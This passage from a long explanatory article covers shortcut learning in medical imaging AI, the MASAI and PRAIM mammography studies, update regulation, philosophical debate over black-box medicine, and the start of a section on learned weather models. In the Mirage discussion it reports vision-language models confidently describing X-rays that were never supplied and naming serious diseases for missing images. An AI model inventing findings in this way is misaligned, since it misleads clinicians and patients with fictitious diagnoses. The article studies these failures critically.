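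Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients with a model that was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and graphed the effect of each factor. The model found the asthma pattern again. It also found two patterns that the original project had not noticed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the 1990s neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern. If so, the decision to hold the network back also protected patients from an error that nobody could have identified at the time.

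### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Experts could check that model because it had only 46 inputs, each with a name such as "age" or "asthma", whereas an X-ray model takes in tens of thousands of pixels. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

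The AUC ("area under the curve") measures a model's performance as the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

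Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%), so information about where an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95% of held-out NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

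About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A model that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone therefore has an AUC of about 0.86, the average of those two shares. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model, which is higher than the network's AUC in Indiana even though the model uses no information about the lungs.

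When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each home hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was about as good. The 0.931 it scored on the two home hospitals combined was misleading, because it included the benefit of knowing the hospital, which a buyer could have mistaken for skill at reading X-rays.

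An experiment confirmed the cause. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When both had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from home and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the home score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise.)

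Models developed for a single hospital can have the same problem. A network could tell without error whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or the wards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two used scanners from different makers, and that one maker's scanners stored images with black and white reversed.

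### COVID-19 detectors that relied on markings and posture

In 2020, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had often taken images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors to see what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 images of infected patients, taken from scientific papers and websites, with NIH images of uninfected patients.

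The detectors did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. The researchers then trained new detectors on the Spanish images, expecting data from one region to contain fewer shortcuts. Those detectors also did well on images from the region but badly on images from elsewhere.

The researchers used three methods to find out why:

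1. They made saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters marking left and right, arrows printed on the image, or its edges.
2. They trained a second kind of network to alter X-rays of uninfected patients until they resembled those of infected ones, and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease and recovery would. It also added and removed markers and changed the borders.
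3. They edited images by hand. Swapping the left-right markers between one infected and one uninfected patient multiplied the second patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and divided the first patient's by about 280. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture multiplied the odds by about 700.

The third method is the most convincing because it changed the suspected clue and measured the effect. As a control, the researchers repeated each kind of edit with 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect than the marker or the shoulders.

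DeGrave and colleagues also found that some possible shortcuts work at more than one hospital. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam through the body, in images from almost any hospital. A detector that relies on such clues may therefore pass an external test without detecting the disease. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance.

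These detectors probably did little harm. *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (Imaging Technology News) reports that at least one published model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors had a laboratory test. All these X-ray networks date from 2020 or earlier, so they show how this kind of failure works but not how often current products fail.

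### Shortcut learning and underspecification

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues called such failures cases of "shortcut learning", in which a network adopts a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The same year, D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem, underspecification, in which a training process can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only the random starting numbers. The copies performed nearly equally on ordinary tests but differently on harder ones, such as eye photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera.

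In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 held-out X-rays, 200 of them from patients with pneumonia. Network A responds to a shadow on the lung, which is visible in 180 of those 200 patients and in 80 of the other 800. Network B responds to the look of images from a portable scanner, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds, including 180 of the 200 with pneumonia and 80 of the other 800. At a second hospital with the same number of patients, staff use the portable scanner for half of all patients, whether or not they have pneumonia.

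| | Correct at first hospital | Pneumonia found there | Correct at second hospital | Pneumonia found there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A (lung shadow) | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 200 | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 200 |
| Network B (portable scanner) | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 200 | 500 of 1,000 | 100 of 200 |

A larger sample from the first hospital would not reveal the difference in these totals, because both networks would still be right 90% of the time. The statistical bound on true error would be equally valid for both.

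Sorting the same data by scanner would reveal it. Twenty of the first hospital's pneumonia patients were X-rayed on the fixed machine. Network B misses all of them, whereas Network A should find about 18. Setting separate accuracy targets for different scenarios, as the National Academies recommend, can expose this kind of failure, but someone has to suspect the scanner first. The data must also include patients who break the pattern. DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset had none, because every infected patient came from one source and every uninfected patient from the other.

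### Removing the image from a medical question

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which accept images along with a written question and are not limited to detecting one disease. Researchers often test their medical ability with multiple-choice questions, whose wording can also contain shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested six models on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. The researchers changed or removed the images and altered the answer options. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the strongest model overall.

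| Change to the questions | Questions | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, *JAMA* | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, NEJM questions that clinicians said required it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, image shown | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
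| Image replaced with one that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

When GPT-5 answered questions without the images they supposedly required, it scored almost twice the 20% expected from random guessing. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options. GPT-5 had apparently been using the options as clues or remembering published questions.

Some of the other results are weaker. When the image was withheld, reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score by only ten questions out of 175, which could be chance. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop after the image swap as reliance on memorised pairs of images and answers. But GPT-5 still chose the answer that fitted the new image about half the time, so it was using the image. The researchers also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

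An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, mainly because it often refused to answer. Refusing would be the right response to a missing X-ray in a hospital, but refusals counted as errors in the scoring.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray, without attaching the images or telling the models they were missing. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the non-existent image more than 60% of the time. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or declined. A failed upload could therefore produce an urgent but fictitious diagnosis.

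The same team trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. It beat every leading vision-language model on the held-out test and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. This is very strong evidence against the benchmark as a measure of X-ray reading, but weaker evidence about the vision-language models, which could have been using the images.

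In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems with downloadable parameters. They repeated each question with another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A system that reads the X-ray should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

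LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers when the truth changed and 14% when it did not, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the finding. Four systems, including Google's Gemma-4-26B, did use the X-ray, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the truth changed. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

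A model can also rely on a written report instead of the image. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, an X-ray and the radiologist's report on it, then replaced the X-ray with another, usually from the same patient. The model changed 4.3% of its answers when it had the report and 20.9% when it didn't. The finding in question was the same in both X-rays in about four-fifths of these trials, but when it differed, the model with the report still changed about as few of its answers. Relying on a radiologist's report is often sensible, but a model that behaves this way would add little to a correct report and would rarely catch a wrong one.

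Newer models score higher, and Gu and colleagues found modest real gains across generations even under their stricter tests, but the problem persists. *Mirage* found that the newest version of a model could invent images more often than older ones. In October, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, reported poor results for seven leading systems on 32 real patient cases. The systems tended to stop reading an image at the first finding, and their answers changed with the format of the question. The study is small, has links to a company and concentrates on unusual cases, so it cannot be used to estimate a general failure rate. In November, *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) reported that three leading models missed or invented findings in artificially generated clinical photographs, especially when a second type of image accompanied them.

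### What the remedies have achieved

Developers can reply that researchers found all these faults, and that people can reduce the faults they find. External testing exposed the inflated score in Zech's study and the weakness of the COVID-19 detectors. This kind of testing is probably the most useful check, but DeGrave and colleagues showed that it misses shortcuts that work at both the training hospital and the test hospital.

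Better data can remove a known shortcut. Balancing the pneumonia rates closed the performance gap between home and Indiana images, though the network could still identify which hospital an image came from. Collecting more images is less dependable. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that more data does not necessarily help, and proposes software that checks a dataset for problems before training.

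*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each trained to look for one kind of shortcut. They detected that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but detected no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. That negative result applies only to the kinds of shortcut the networks were trained to look for. One of the three collections, BIMCV, had also supplied the images of infected patients in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. Models trained on those images, combined with images of uninfected patients from another collection, performed poorly on X-rays from elsewhere.

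Inspecting models has revealed faults that accuracy scores did not show. Inspection also made faults easy to repair when the model was readable, and Caruana and colleagues lost no accuracy by using such a model. Saliency maps and edited X-rays can identify a shortcut in an image network but do not remove it, and developers who suppress one shortcut may strengthen another, as happened with the pictures of cars and cows.

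For vision-language models, the simplest remedy is to run every test again without the images. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and removed every question that any of them answered correctly. This removed about three-quarters of the questions across three benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on one of the medical benchmarks fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. The drop overstates how much the model relies on text, because the method also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck and keeps questions whose wording is misleading. On another benchmark, with five options per question, GPT-5.1's score fell to 15.4%, below the 20% expected by chance. The researchers recommend the method only for comparing models with each other.

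A similar check can run while a system is in use. In a companion study by the same group, a controlling program compared the answers several heart-imaging models gave with and without the image. The individual models still invented images, but the controlling program eliminated these from the system's answers without reducing diagnostic accuracy. Asking a model to be careful seems to achieve much less. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues warned MedGemma that the report might be wrong, the model was no more responsive to the X-ray.

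Human readers take shortcuts too, as the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where DeGrave's team worked, pointed out when it announced the COVID-19 results. Radiologists call their habit of looking less carefully after the first finding "satisfaction of search". They also use some of the same clues as the networks. A doctor who sees that an X-ray came from a portable scanner may reasonably infer that the patient was too ill to walk. But she knows why the clue works, so she can ignore it on a ward where everyone gets a portable scan, which Network B has no means of doing.

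Doctors make mistakes too, which is a good reason to compare a system with them instead of with perfection, and the system can do better. But every copy of a network has the same faults, as in a robotaxi fleet. Adding a second network may not help much, since Sharma and colleagues found that systems from different companies missed the same findings and recommended the same wrong treatment. It takes a clinical trial to measure what happens to patients when doctors use such a system, and none of these remedies replaces one.

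## Breast-cancer screening with a system nobody can fully explain

Breast screening is one of the few uses of medical AI that researchers have tested in a large randomised trial. Women in a screening programme have regular mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and nearly all of them are healthy. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, tested whether software could select which mammograms needed a second reader.

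### How the software divided the work

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how clinics used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial neural network. Its makers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from more than ten countries. Nobody can fully explain how its parameters turn an image into a result. Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.

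One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, could display marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. The software flagged the highest-scoring 1%, and the radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman on its own. The clinics relied on it to decide whose mammograms needed no second reading, and it put 92% of the women in that group. An early analysis covered the first 39,996 women in the AI group, all but 306 of whom received a score.

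| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

These figures include only the cancers that radiologists found. If the software gave a low score to a mammogram with a visible cancer, and the single reader missed it too, nobody would find the cancer until later, perhaps when the woman noticed a lump.

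### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women. The trial's main measure was the frequency of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis of the same women, which found a 44.2% reduction in the number of readings and the detection rates given below.

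| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The increase in detection is unlikely to be due to chance (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The evidence for a drop in interval cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided that the saving in work would justify up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper limit, 18% more, falls just inside that margin. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening is not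 much worse on this measure, but not whether it is better. An 18% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women.

The rise in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would presumably have turned up at the next screening or later, when some would have been harder to treat. But some might never have made the woman ill, and finding those led to unnecessary treatment. In the early analysis, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never do. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

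### What the German study leaves open

PRAIM, a larger study in Germany, also found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI, but it did not randomly assign women to groups. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and either could use a viewer with AI made by the company Vara, which employed some of the researchers. The software tagged more than half of the examinations "normal". It also raised an alert when a radiologist was about to clear an examination the software had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 204 cancers after an alert led them to reconsider, and 20 in examinations the software had tagged normal.

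For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues describe the resulting bias as severe and had to change their planned analysis.

Their correction estimates the probability, e, that radiologists would read a given examination with AI, based on who the readers were and how the software had tagged it. Examinations read with AI then get a weight of 1 − e and the others a weight of e, so if e is 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. After weighting, the two groups have the same mix of readers and tags.

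| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recalls, so the conclusions depend heavily on it. However, it can balance only the factors used to calculate e. Even if AI made no difference, an unrecorded habit of reading more of the cancers in the AI viewer could produce rates of 6.7 and 5.7 by shifting about 114 of the study's 2,881 cancers into the AI group.

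Nothing suggests that this happened, and the habit the researchers did find biased the results against AI. They also tested their method on a sham intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so there could still be a hidden bias that is sizeable compared with the reported gain of 17.6%.

PRAIM mainly adds variety, with 119 radiologists and scanners from five manufacturers. Its agreement with MASAI makes it less likely that the Swedish result depended on one unusual clinic. More than half of the additional cancers were again in situ, and the study has not yet reported interval cancers.

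### Why randomisation needs no account of mechanism

MASAI needed no such correction, because a random-number generator assigned each examination after the radiographer had taken the images. Each woman has two possible outcomes: Y₁ if the software sorts her mammogram and Y₀ if it does not. Researchers can observe only one of them. But if chance alone decides which, neither group has systematically denser breasts, better readers or more cancer, and so, apart from random variation,

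average of (Y₁ − Y₀) over all the women = average outcome in the AI group − average outcome in the control group

This reasoning does not depend on how the software arrives at its scores. If the network uses a shortcut, the trial also measures the effects of that shortcut. A similar trial would have exposed the pneumonia model's error about asthma, because patients with asthma whom the model sent home would have died more often than patients with asthma in the control group.

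The trial, however, compared two ways of running a screening clinic. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, and Lång and colleagues intended the scores to make them less likely to raise false alarms over low-risk mammograms and more alert to high-risk ones. The result therefore applies to the combination of software, instructions and radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience. It supports having low-scoring mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two, but not by the software alone.

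The evidence also comes from particular equipment and a particular population. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) lists limits that the researchers acknowledged, including one make of scanner, one AI system, one round of screening and no data on race or ethnicity. The setting matters too. Radiologists in the United States normally read mammograms alone, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that a closely related version of Transpara brought no significant benefits there. The software cannot save a second reading in a clinic that uses only one reader, although it might still help that reader find more cancers.

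### When the scanner changes

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 stored Swiss mammograms. With one cut-off score for all scanners, the software flagged 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on the Philips machine (23 of 35). Radiologists had found 94.3% of the cancers on the Philips images, so most of those cancers were visible, but the software gave lower scores to everything from that machine. According to the manufacturer, most of the software's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners.

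Setting a separate cut-off for each machine raised the Philips figure to 77.1%. Even that probably overstates performance, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same mammograms they then tested on.

Some systems are less affected by equipment. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that another system's sensitivity varied only from 76.9% to 79.9% across three makes of scanner in the United Kingdom. But a clinic can't know how much equipment affects the system it has bought without testing it on its own machines.

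Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a similar problem when they tried Google's system at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. They had set its cut-off using mammograms from 2016. On new mammograms, the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked women with cancer above women without it about as well as before, so the main problem was the cut-off. The researchers changed it after about two weeks, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

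The software used in MASAI may have scored examinations a little differently in different places. It gave the top score to 7.2% of women in Sweden, where the scanners were made by GE, and the same main version gave it to 10.1% of examinations in a Norwegian study that used Siemens scanners. The women's ages also differed, so the scanners may not be the reason. The share of top scores determines how many women get a second reader. Clinics can monitor that share every week, whereas a rise in missed cancers could take two years to show.

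### When the software changes

Transpara's makers released version 2.1 for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the final results for version 1.7 appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the 117,709 examinations in the Norwegian study. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 689 of the 737 cancers that screening had found, and version 1.7 gave it to 642.

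That net gain of 47 is the 58 cancers that moved up to the top score minus the 11 negative flips, which moved down from it. Under MASAI's rule, those 11 would have lost their second reader. Some of the losses could be more serious than their small number implies. The update moved nine of the highest-grade invasive cancers up and six down, a net gain of only three. Among interval cancers, 23 moved up and 24 moved down, so the number with the top score fell from 90 to 89.

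A new trial for every version would take years, and the software would be out of date before the trial ended. A manufacturer normally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, before making a significant change. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can instead approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The manufacturer may then release an update without a new application if the update stays within the plan and passes its tests.

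Suppose a plan allowed retraining on images from new scanners as long as, on a fixed set of stored mammograms, sensitivity fell by no more than one percentage point and false alarms rose by no more than a set amount. This test can stop a clearly worse version, but it cannot measure how radiologists will respond to the new scores, and a manufacturer that keeps reusing the test set can gradually tune the software to it. Limits on the totals alone would also miss negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A stricter plan could limit negative flips directly and allow fewer of them for aggressive cancers.

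The plan therefore applies some of the trial's evidence to the new version, which assumes that software that does at least as well on stored images will do at least as well in a clinic. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions against known outcomes. Those tests would help check how well the software reads the images, but not how well radiologists read them when using it.

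### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known defence of relying on such systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argued that people who demand explanations from medical AI hold it to a standard that medicine does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. Careful evidence that patients do better with these treatments justifies their use. London concluded that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one could harm patients, though he wanted each system validated for the specific task it would perform.

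Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats often preceded sudden death. The reasoning was plausible, and the drugs did suppress the beats. But in a later randomised trial, patients who took either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect, however, because a software company may replace its network several times in a few years, whereas an aspirin tablet made today contains the same molecule as the one in an old trial. London's argument is strongest for a fixed version used in the setting where it was tested. Knowing the mechanism would help most when the version or setting changes, because it could indicate whether a change such as a new scanner is likely to make a difference.

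Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a related position in 2021. They drew on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. A doctor who knows that a system is usually right may therefore be justified in believing its output without knowing how it works. Durán and Jongsma call this trust, but it is closer to reliance in the sense used here. Grote and colleagues list the four kinds of evidence that the position requires: formal checks and performance on benchmarks, tests under varied conditions, a record of successes and failures in use, and the judgement of relevant experts. Durán and Jongsma added that even when a belief is justified, what the doctor ought to do also depends on the patient's values.

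Grote and colleagues object that a history of use and expert judgement are good evidence only where a field already has sound standards for using such systems, and that AI is unsettling those standards. This objection largely doesn't apply to mammography, because screening programmes were counting interval cancers (those diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due) long before they used AI.

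### The objection from strange errors

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue that a count of errors leaves out something important. They imagine an oncologist who judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy and a medical AI that judges her ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases and the AI in 990. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that this better record is enough to make the AI's judgment the better justified one.

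In a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a man called Roger identifies pictures of cubes and is nearly always right, but on a rare occasion when he is wrong, he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that this mistake would undermine our confidence in Roger's beliefs about cubes, including his correct ones. Neural networks have made similar errors. In a well-known case from 2014, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

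Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error as one that results from a change in the input that people don't notice or consider irrelevant, and that would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the right answer. When we judge a human expert by her record, we can usually ignore the kinds of mistakes she makes, because we make similar ones ourselves and know roughly what to expect. We have no such knowledge of a network, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs believe that nobody can anticipate its strange errors without a theory of what causes them.

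They do not conclude that hospitals should reject these systems. They consider a rule admitting only models whose errors never exceed a set degree of strangeness, but find that no finite series of tests can prove a stranger error impossible, and that the rule might exclude an accurate model in favour of a less accurate one whose mistakes look normal.

The chemotherapy example doesn't fit the argument very well, because eligibility is a yes-or-no question, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that the answer to such a question can be radically wrong. Their better example is a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses and mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis.

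### When the kind of error matters

The doctor in their example makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the machine makes 10. A simple way to compare them is

expected harm = number of errors × share that nobody catches × average harm of an uncaught error

Let an ordinary error that nobody catches do one unit of harm. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Assumption | Doctor | Machine |
|---|---|---|
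| Every error does the same harm and nobody catches any | 50 | 10 |
| One of the machine's ten errors does 50 times the usual harm | 50 | 59 |
| A colleague catches 90% of the doctor's errors and none of the machine's | 5 | 10 |
| A colleague catches half of the doctor's errors and 90% of the machine's, because they look absurd | 25 | 1 |

On the first assumption, only the number of errors matters, because a patient has no reason to prefer 50 familiar errors to 10 strange ones that do the same harm. The second row supports Rathkopf and Heinrichs, since the machine does more harm than the doctor if its errors are on average more than five times as serious as the doctor's.

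The last row shows that a system can be safer when its errors are strange, because anyone who looks at the picture can see that a cube is not a hippopotamus. Strange errors are dangerous mainly when nobody looks, or when the person looking doesn't know the right answer.

A missed breast cancer is rarely obvious, and software can make it harder for a person to catch. Sánchez describes a small experiment in which ten British readers examined 60 mammogram cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without its help and 39% with it. Because the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, the experiment does not show how large the effect is in a clinic, but it does show that readers' errors depend on the machine's. MASAI avoided this problem by counting the cancers that the software and radiologists missed together.

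Errors that many sites share, like robotaxi crashes that come in batches, affect the evidence about the average error rate more than the rate itself. Suppose 100 hospitals each treat 1,000 patients a year, and their doctors make 5,000 errors a year in total. The machine makes 500 in a normal year, but one year in 20 a scanner update disrupts every copy and it makes 10,500. Its long-run average is 1,000 a year, a fifth of the doctors' total. If every error does the same harm, the machine remains the better choice. But a one-year study would have a 95% chance of missing the bad year, and would then report half the true error rate. Including all 100 hospitals would not help, because the bad year affects them all at once. In that year, the extra errors might also do more harm than usual if they overwhelmed the staff who normally correct mistakes.

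A trial also provides little evidence about very rare errors. If some kind of error never occurred among the roughly 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group, we can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its rate is below about 1 in 17,600. Doctors and regulators already accept this kind of uncertainty about drugs. In the late 1950s doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women as a mild sedative, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Regulators responded by demanding better testing and by monitoring drugs after approval, but they did not require a complete explanation of how each drug works.

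How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the system can do. In MASAI, the software could wrongly remove a second reading, draw a radiologist's attention away from a cancer or prompt an unnecessary recall. Each of these errors can seriously harm a woman, but screening programmes already count such harms. No test can rule out errors with stranger causes, but restricting the system's outputs limits the harm that any one of them can do. A system that can choose among hundreds of diagnoses, or recommend any treatment at any dose, has no such limit.

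## Weather models facing extremes they were never shown

The MASAI results apply to women and equipment like those in the trial. Weather forecasters cannot limit themselves to familiar cases, because their most important warnings concern storms and heatwaves with few or no precedents. Tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Since 2025, cyclone forecasters have relied partly on models that learned from past weather.

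### Two ways to calculate tomorrow's weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells. It uses equations for the motion of air, the conservation of energy and the behaviour of water vapour to calculate how each cell changes over a few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. Some processes, such as the growth of a single cloud, are too small for the cells to capture, so scientists approximate them with formulas partly tuned to observations.

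A learned model contains none of these equations. FourCastNet, which Nvidia released in 2022, describes the atmosphere by 20 quantities, such as wind, temperature and pressure, at points up to 28 km apart around the globe. A neural network M with parameters θ turns this description, x, into a description of the atmosphere six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Feeding the network's output back in gives a 12-hour forecast, and 20 rounds give a five-day forecast. The network is trained to predict what the weather did next, using examples from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, so it learns from physics only indirectly. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) say in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that such models, once trained, are 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as the best physics-based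 ones.

### What the forecasting centres run in 2026

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced a learned model called AIFS in February 2025 and an ensemble version that July. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself, and their spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is. ECMWF upgraded both AIFS and its physics-based model, the IFS, on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

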